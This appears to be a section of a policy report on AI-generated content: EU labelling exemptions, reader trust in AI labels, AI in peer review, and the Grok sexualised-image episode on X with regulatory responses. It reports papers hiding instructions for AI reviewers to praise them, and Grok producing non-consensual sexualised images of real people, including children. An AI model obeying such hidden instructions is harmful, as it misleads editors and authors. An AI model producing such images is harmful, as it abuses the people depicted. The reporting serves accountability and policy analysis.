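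Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal in the summer of 2025 for AI use, compared with 0.7% of the papers' articles in the main collection. Guest writers, including politicians and executives, wrote most of the flagged opinion articles, while the rate for veteran columnists was below 0.5%. Editors can ask staff reporters for notes, but may hesitate to question a senator about who wrote an article. Russell and colleagues suggest that newspapers require outside contributors to submit a statement of how they used AI with their work.

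### When human review removes the label

Those articles were American, so no European labelling rule applied to them. A publisher in the EU can leave an AI-generated article on a matter of public interest unlabelled only if the article has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

The European Commission interprets public interest broadly in its guidelines. Text about lead in a town's water clearly qualifies, as does a summary of a town council's decision or an article on diets and disease. Fantasy novels and most advertisements do not. A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it doesn't count as published.

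The guidelines also require the reviewer to know the subject, examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. An editorial policy alone is not enough. The rules apply to Heron's draft roughly as follows.

| What the newspaper does | Does the article need a label? |
|---|---|
| An editor checks the lead figures and quotes, then approves the article | No |
| An editor corrects the grammar and approves it | Yes |
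| Another AI system reviews it, and an editor skims the result | Yes |
| An editor checks and approves it, then an AI tool rewrites part of it | Yes |
| A reporter writes the article, AI translates it, and a person reviews the translation | No |

The fourth case could easily catch out a newspaper that lets software shorten or update articles automatically after an editor has approved them.

Whoever holds editorial responsibility must also bear ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission says publishers should make the responsible person's or organisation's contact details easy to find, though it would accept putting them in a website's terms and conditions. Organisations outside the press can also use the exemption, such as a research centre for a blog that its staff have reviewed, or a public agency for a safety warning that an official has approved.

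### Does the exemption reward real checking?

The voluntary code on marking and labelling adds little work for the press. Under the version that Bontcheva and colleagues finished in June 2026, media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must identify who holds editorial responsibility and describe the staff and procedures they use for review. No signatory has to keep a record of each review.

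An earlier draft would also have required publishers using the exemption to record when they approved a text and which version. The Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists objected in *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026) that this would allow "indirect governmental oversight of editorial decisions". They wanted the law to presume that media outlets with legal responsibility for their content also exercise editorial control. Broadcasters likewise argued, in a letter described by EBU (2026), that they already work under strict standards and human responsibility.

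In *AI-generated journalism*, Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues (2024) worried that exempting text under editorial control would leave almost nothing subject to the duty to label, because media organisations exercise some kind of editorial control over nearly everything they publish. They would require a label unless a journalist had substantially transformed the AI's text, because even fact-checked text still comes from AI and readers may care about that.

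The Commission's guidelines settle part of this dispute. They reject the broadest reading, because cursory approval isn't enough to leave an article unlabelled. They also reject the Amsterdam proposal, because an editor who checks every sentence can leave the article unlabelled without changing anything. This seems sensible if the aim is accuracy, since a requirement to transform the text could encourage editors to reword correct sentences when they should be calling the laboratory to check the facts.

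The rule is hard to enforce. The Media and Journalism Research Center, which is studying how European newsrooms apply it, explains in *Who has to say it was AI?* that outsiders cannot tell whether an outlet complies. An article without a label may be human-written, fall outside the rule or have had a proper review. Invented quotes in an unlabelled article would be good evidence that nobody had checked the facts properly, but an authority would also have to show that AI wrote the article, because human-written articles need no label.

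The unions are right that a government could misuse approval records, for example to find out who handled a story about a minister. But the presumption they want would make the exemption depend on what kind of company the publisher is rather than on what it did. Most of the newspapers in Russell and colleagues' study would presumably have qualified, including those that printed invented claims. Publishers could instead keep the records themselves and show them only to a court or an independent press council after a complaint. This would give editors a reason to check generated text without letting officials routinely inspect the records.

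Publishers have another reason to claim that they review everything. The European Media Freedom Act gives media companies some protection when large platforms want to remove their content, including advance notice in many cases. To qualify, a company must declare, among other things, that it does not publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* discusses how this declaration interacts with the labelling exemption. A false declaration could help a publisher obtain both the protection and the exemption, but it would also give rivals and readers a specific claim to challenge.

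Few news publishers have signed the labelling part of the code. The European Commission's early list of 192 signatories includes many consultancies and advertising agencies, and several publishers from Lithuania and Greece, such as Delfi and Dimokratia. A publisher's absence from the list is weak evidence about whether it complies, because the code lets media companies keep their existing procedures.

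### What labels do to readers' trust

The exemption is worth having because labels tend to make readers trust an article less. University of Zurich researchers showed headlines to nearly 2,000 people in two experiments, separate from the Reddit experiment. According to The Decoder's *People distrust headlines labeled as AI-generated*, a label made people less likely to believe a headline and less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. Participants seem to have assumed that AI had written the whole article.

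Kim, Lee and Park found a similar effect when they combined 41 results from 31 studies. People rated news labelled as AI-written slightly less credible than news labelled as human-written, and the effect was larger when a person had actually written the article. A newspaper that wrongly labels a reporter's work as AI-written could therefore harm the reporter more than the same label would harm Heron.

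Newsrooms hope to soften the effect by explaining how they used AI and who checked it, but the evidence that this works is mixed. For the laboratory study *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), Prajod, Cools and colleagues gave 40 people short articles on politics and lifestyle that AI had edited or largely written. Each article had no notice about AI use, a one-line notice, or a longer one that described how AI was used, mentioned human review and gave an address for reporting errors. After each session, participants decided whether they would subscribe to the fictional newspaper.

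One-line notices of AI use left trust and subscriptions about the same, while longer notices reduced both. About two-thirds of participants still said they preferred the detailed version. The sample was small, and readers may have reacted to what sounded like more AI use rather than to the extra detail. For lightly edited articles, the short notice mentioned only an extra layer of editing, while the long one listed help with structure, language and fact-checking.

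A larger project found nearly the opposite. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes work with 10 newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland, which put notices about AI use on real stories and asked readers to take a survey. Of those who responded, 42% said the notice made them less likely to trust the story, and 30% said it made them more likely to. People who dislike AI may have been more likely to respond. The effects were smaller in separate experiments with a broader sample of Americans.

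| Use of AI disclosed | Change in trust in the news organisation |
|---|---|
| Transcribing interviews or analysing documents | Small but statistically significant fall |
| Writing a first draft that a person then edited | Fall, but not statistically significant |
| Summarising a story | Fall, but not statistically significant |
| Translating a story | Almost none |

Differences this small may be partly noise, since it would be odd if readers minded transcription more than AI-written drafts. Among people who saw that a newsroom had used AI, confidence in the newsroom rose as the notice gave more detail. But confidence was highest among people who saw no notice or a notice that no AI was used. Toff and Simon found in earlier research that listing an article's sources reduced the loss of trust. Such a list may be the best thing to add, because it gives readers something to check.

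Publishers can also make a notice so discreet that readers miss it. In Trusting News' experiments, over 80% of people spotted a notice at the bottom of the article or beside it, but only 44% spotted one that appeared when they moved the cursor over an icon. The icon design would probably not satisfy the European rule that people must be able to see a required label without doing anything special.

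Readers say they want to know about AI use even when a person has checked the text. In earlier research by Trusting News, 94% wanted journalists to be open about it, and *More Human or More AI?* (2026) notes that readers want to know where content came from even in cases that Article 50 exempts. The exemption therefore lets publishers withhold information that readers want, but it also gives them a good commercial reason to pay for a fact-check. If the fact-check happens, readers of the water article probably gain more from it than they would from a label.

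### Authors and reviewers at scientific journals

Scientific journals assign responsibility much as newspapers do. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, says a chatbot cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. Human authors may use AI but must disclose it and check the result. *Science* banned AI-generated text in January 2023, then allowed it with disclosure that November.

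Many authors do not disclose their use of AI. The American Association for Cancer Research ran its submissions through the AI-text detector Pangram and found probable AI text in 23% of the abstracts it received in 2024. Fewer than a quarter of the authors who appeared to have used AI had told the journals, even though the journals required it. Some may have thought that the rule didn't cover help with English. News readers judge articles more harshly when they are labelled as using AI, so authors may also fear that reviewers will mark their papers down.

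A journal's second readers are peer reviewers, researchers who assess a paper before the journal accepts it. They are more independent of the author than a newspaper's copy editor is of the reporter, but many of them now use AI too. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences. The estimate is based on how often certain words appeared in these reviews compared with reviews from before ChatGPT. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline.

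By late 2025 the problem had grown. *Nature* reported that Pangram's maker had examined about 75,800 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference and judged 21% of them to be entirely AI-generated. Such reviews may still be useful, because an AI model may spot an error that a tired reviewer would miss. But the author was promised an expert's judgment, and if several reviewers paste the paper into the same model, the editor may mistake that model's opinion for several independent ones.

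Authors have also tried to exploit AI reviews. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise the work, some in white text on a white background. A reviewer who gave such a file to a chatbot might pass on its praise without ever seeing the instruction.

### When text costs almost nothing

Writing a paper used to take so long that few people submitted large numbers of bad ones. AI makes writing much faster, but somebody still has to spend hours reading each paper.

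Suppose a conference receives 800 papers, of which 200 are good. Its reviewers accept 80% of the good ones and 10% of the weak ones. Then AI helps people submit another 800 papers, all weak, and no additional reviewers volunteer.

| | Good papers accepted | Weak papers accepted | Weak share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 papers | 160 | 60 | 27% |
| 1,600 papers, reviewed just as carefully | 160 | 140 | 47% |
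| 1,600 papers, with half the time for each | 140 | 210 | 60% |

The numbers are invented, and the last row assumes that hurried reviewers accept 70% of good papers and 15% of weak ones. Even if the reviewers' work did not get worse, nearly half of the accepted papers would be weak. The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because AI helps people write good papers too, but reviewers cannot tell which papers are good without reading them.

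Volunteer moderators at arXiv, a preprint server where researchers post papers before peer review, check whether a paper is suitable but do not review it fully. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the server's announcement. From October 1, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, which it called a stopgap.

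Submissions then rose to a record 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. This doesn't prove that the cap failed, because submissions might have risen further without it. But a cap of two affects only the most prolific submitters, so it cannot help much if thousands of people who used to submit one paper a year now submit three.

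STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has tried to make authors think harder before they submit. Its organisers say in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers to the 2027 conference. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

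The video tests whether an author understands the result, which the paper no longer shows. An author could read out an AI-written script, but because names are public, colleagues may later ask questions. In November the public list had 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in either of the two previous years. So the fear of embarrassment did not keep numbers down, though it may have kept out some of the worst papers. The videos may also help reviewers decide which papers to read closely.

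Checking generated text is especially hard for Wikipedia, because almost anyone can edit it and most checking happens after publication. Volunteers normally spend at least a week discussing whether to delete a doubtful article, and one person with a chatbot could create many more in that time. In August 2025 the English-language Wikipedia therefore adopted a rule that lets an administrator immediately delete a page if AI evidently wrote it and no person properly reviewed it. The administrator needs clear signs, such as references to books that do not exist or a leftover sentence addressed to the chatbot's user.

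In March 2026 the volunteers went further and banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles. They made exceptions for small corrections to an editor's own writing and for translations, which the editor must check. The ban is stricter than the European exemption, but volunteers will struggle to enforce it against someone who removes the obvious signs. The 2025 deletion rule is easier to apply because it targets missing review more than the use of AI. Contributors who look up every reference to avoid deletion also save volunteers some of the checking.

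## Who acts when harmful generated content is already public?

The resident whom Heron misquoted in the water article can ask the newspaper for a correction. But if somebody uses an AI tool to make a fake nude image from a photo of that resident and posts it on a social network, no editor has seen it, and the resident has to contact the platform first.

### From a user's report to a court

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act sets out most of the process. The resident reports the image, and the platform's software or moderators decide whether to remove it. The resident or the person who posted it can then appeal to the platform, which must not use software alone to decide the appeal. After that, either can go to an outside dispute body, a private organisation certified by a national regulator.

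| Who decides | Independent of the platform? | Does the decision bind the platform? |
|---|---|---|
| The platform, after a report or an appeal | No | It is the platform's own decision |
| An outside dispute body (EU) | Yes, though platforms pay most of the fees | No |
| The Oversight Board (Meta's platforms only) | Partly; Meta funds it through a trust | Yes for single posts, no for policy |
| A regulator | Yes | Yes, though the platform can challenge it in court |
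| A court | Yes | Yes |

Regulators mostly judge a platform's procedures and leave decisions about individual posts to the platform. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, does not tell platforms which posts to take down, according to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026). Australia's regulator can order the removal of a particular image, but in many countries a victim who wants a binding decision from outside the platform has to go to court, which is slow and expensive.

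### Grok's images on X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, now called SpaceXAI, which also owns the social network X. In early 2026, anyone on X could ask Grok's account there to alter a stranger's photo, and it would post the result publicly.

In May 2025, 404 Media reported that Grok would "remove her clothes" in public, in an article listed in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Sexualized Grok images spread widely on X after it offered users a photo-editing feature on December 29, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later, Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson,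 2026).

*Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) includes estimates of how many of the images were sexual, made by the newspaper and two campaigning research groups, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and AI Forensics.

| Who measured | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 525,000, sorted by AI models and partly checked by hand | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million overall |
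| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random 20,000 | About 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or just over 3 million overall |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |

The results differ partly because they are based on different definitions; the center, for example, counted swimwear. None of the percentages measures how many people had agreed to the edit, and some users were presumably altering pictures of themselves.

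The center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which it scaled up to more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few of these images, the true figure could by chance be between about 19,000 and 28,000, even if the center judged every age correctly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 as child sexual abuse material, but the center did not apply that legal definition. The New York Times' lower estimate for women comes to 200,000 images a day. By comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

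X at first put the responsibility on users. A spokesperson said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour*. On January 8, X let only paying users generate images through Grok's account, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later, it said the account would no longer put real people in bikinis or similar clothing for any user. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

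These changes did not at first cover Grok's own website and app. The website required no login and checked ages with a tick box, according to the Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok’d*. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights child abuse imagery, said the app had been used to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Reuters also found that Grok still made sexualised images of people after users told it they had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

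### What have regulators achieved?

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest, by blocking Grok, and France opened an investigation, according to Lawfare. India demanded explanations. Some of the bans ended after Grok's developer added safety measures, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026).

Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases ask a court to block the site. By mid-October it had made no finding, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content after X fixed a fault in its age checks for pornography. That fault was not directly related to the Grok reports.

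Ofcom could not investigate images made in the separate Grok service because Britain's Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. Ofcom says SpaceXAI nevertheless blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothing on the service after talks with the regulator, and later stopped British users from making or viewing pornography with it. So far Ofcom has got more from the company by talking to it than by using its powers, although the threat of those powers probably helped.

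The European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The Commission opened a formal investigation on January 26, 2026, and had not decided the case by early December. These cases can take years, partly because companies have a right to answer the findings. The Commission began investigating Meta in April 2024 and issued preliminary findings on scam advertisements, some of them AI-generated, on December 3, 2026, according to *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026). At that pace, it would issue preliminary findings on Grok in autumn 2028.

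Political pressure may slow action further. Lawfare reports that Musk called the criticism censorship and that the US State Department warned Britain that "nothing is off the table when it comes to free speech".

### Did the model fail, or the platform?

The AI system and the platform both contributed to the harm. The AI system carried out requests it should have refused. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to Vergnolle, while an outside estimate put Grok's users at 83.5 million a month by the end of the year. The platform then published the resulting pictures automatically, often underneath the victim's own post. Someone who made the same picture in the app would still have wronged the victim, but would have had to find an audience for it.

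A check before release could easily have caught the first failure. Anyone with a few photos and the word "bikini" would probably have found it within minutes, unlike the one-in-a-thousand fault that a tester of Heron might miss. But the check might not have changed much. The company had already received a public warning in May 2025, and an outside tester without the power to delay the feature could only have repeated that warning. A test of the model alone would also have missed the fourteenfold jump in images, which depended on how X offered and promoted the feature.

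European law already required X to do a broader check itself. Before adding a function that critically changes its risks, a very large platform must assess them and send the Commission a report. The Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok, according to its 2026 press release *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle read X's three yearly risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The law's yearly outside audits are supposed to catch such gaps, but they happen after the product is in use. Outside researchers could have helped too, but Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, that X blocked research into sexualised images on the platform.

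### The European ban on nudification apps

Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). That is more than double the maximum for failing to mark generated content.

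The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban, which covers apps built to make the forbidden material. It also covers general tools if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Safeguards could include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and responding to reports of misuse. Users break the ban only if they set out to make the forbidden material. Where national law allows it, authorised testers may still check whether a system can produce child abuse images, a test that could otherwise be a crime.

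The second rule fits Grok well, but the definition of an intimate image fits it less well. The definition covers genitals, exposed buttocks or female breasts, and sexually explicit activity, but excludes partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, so many of the bikini pictures seem to fall outside the ban. One of the fakes that helped prompt the ban showed Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Privacy and image rights may still protect people in such pictures. A broader ban might have covered swimwear shops that let customers try on clothes virtually.

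Victims can go to court or complain to the national authorities and the AI Office, which divide enforcement much as they do for the marking rules. UA.News reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still available in the EU on the first day of the ban, and that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities they need. The Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta that day what they were doing about nudification apps on their services, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

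When the Commission examines AI built into one of the largest platforms, such as Grok on X, it is supposed to start from the platform's own risk assessments. Those assessments will be little help if the platform has left the AI out of them.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, a group of outside experts, reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. X has no similar body. Meta must carry out the board's decision on a post unless that would break the law. It must respond publicly to the board's policy advice but can reject it. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. It cannot take this money back if it dislikes a decision, but the board will eventually need more.

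In July 2024 Meta's Oversight Board decided two cases about AI-generated nude images of famous women, one Indian and one American. A user had reported the Indian image on Instagram, but Meta automatically closed the report because nobody had reviewed it within 48 hours, and then automatically closed the user's appeal. Meta removed the image only after the board took up the case. It removed the American image much faster because it had already added that picture to a database used to find copies. Meta had added it after news coverage, which few victims can count on. The board ruled that both images had to stay off Meta's platforms and recommended clearer rules against non-consensual sexual images.

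The board gave one Indian woman a remedy that Meta had denied her, but it can do this for very few people because it chooses only a few dozen cases a year from hundreds of thousands of appeals. Its decision in her case came months after the original report.

The board's advice has sometimes had a wider effect. In February 2024 it agreed that Meta could leave up a misleadingly edited video of President Biden. Meta's rule covered only AI-made videos that showed people saying things they had not said, but this one was edited without AI and showed Biden doing something he had not done. The board called the rule incoherent and recommended labelling more manipulated content instead of removing it. That April Meta announced broader labels and said it would stop removing videos just because they were manipulated. Meta was free to refuse, but the advice was easy to accept because labels require less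 judgment than removals. The case is therefore weak evidence that the board could persuade Meta to make a harder change.

### Removal within 48 hours

The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. It also gave platforms a year to set up a way to request removal. Since May 2026, a platform that receives a valid request has had to remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. The requirement took effect too late for the Grok images of January 2026, and the Act's definition of an intimate image would also leave out many of the bikini edits.

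Britain now has a 48-hour rule too, but the EU has no fixed deadline, according to Shultz, Heumann and colleagues in *Targeted and Ignored* (2026). They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages from sites that had been taken down. Most of the harm was on small sites, often based abroad, whose operators can ignore a deadline more easily than Meta can.

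A removal deadline also depends on victims finding the images, and it does little when a tool produces them in large numbers. Suppose a tool posts 200,000 sexualised images a day, as Grok did, and victims report every one immediately. If the platform takes the full 48 hours to remove each image, 400,000 will be online at any moment. Stopping the tool from making them works much better.

Platforms can meet a deadline most easily by removing everything that anyone reports. Someone could use a false request to have a lawful picture removed, such as a news photograph of a protest. The Take It Down Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith and does not require them to offer an appeal to the person who posted it.

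Suppose a platform receives 1,000 genuine removal requests and 50 false ones. If it grants them all, it takes down 50 lawful posts. If hurried moderators check each request, catching 80% of the false ones but wrongly rejecting 5% of the genuine ones, only 10 lawful posts come down, but 50 victims' images stay up. For intimate images, it seems better to remove first and let the poster appeal to a human moderator, because the platform can restore a picture it wrongly removed but can't undo strangers having seen a victim's image. For a disputed political video, it is usually better to check first, since a removal in the last days of a campaign could do as much damage as the video.

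Regulators also find speed easier to measure than accuracy. In May 2026 X promised Ofcom to review reports of suspected terrorist and illegal hate content within 24 hours on average. X's first quarterly figures met that target, but Ofcom still had concerns about how effectively X was taking down the illegal posts.
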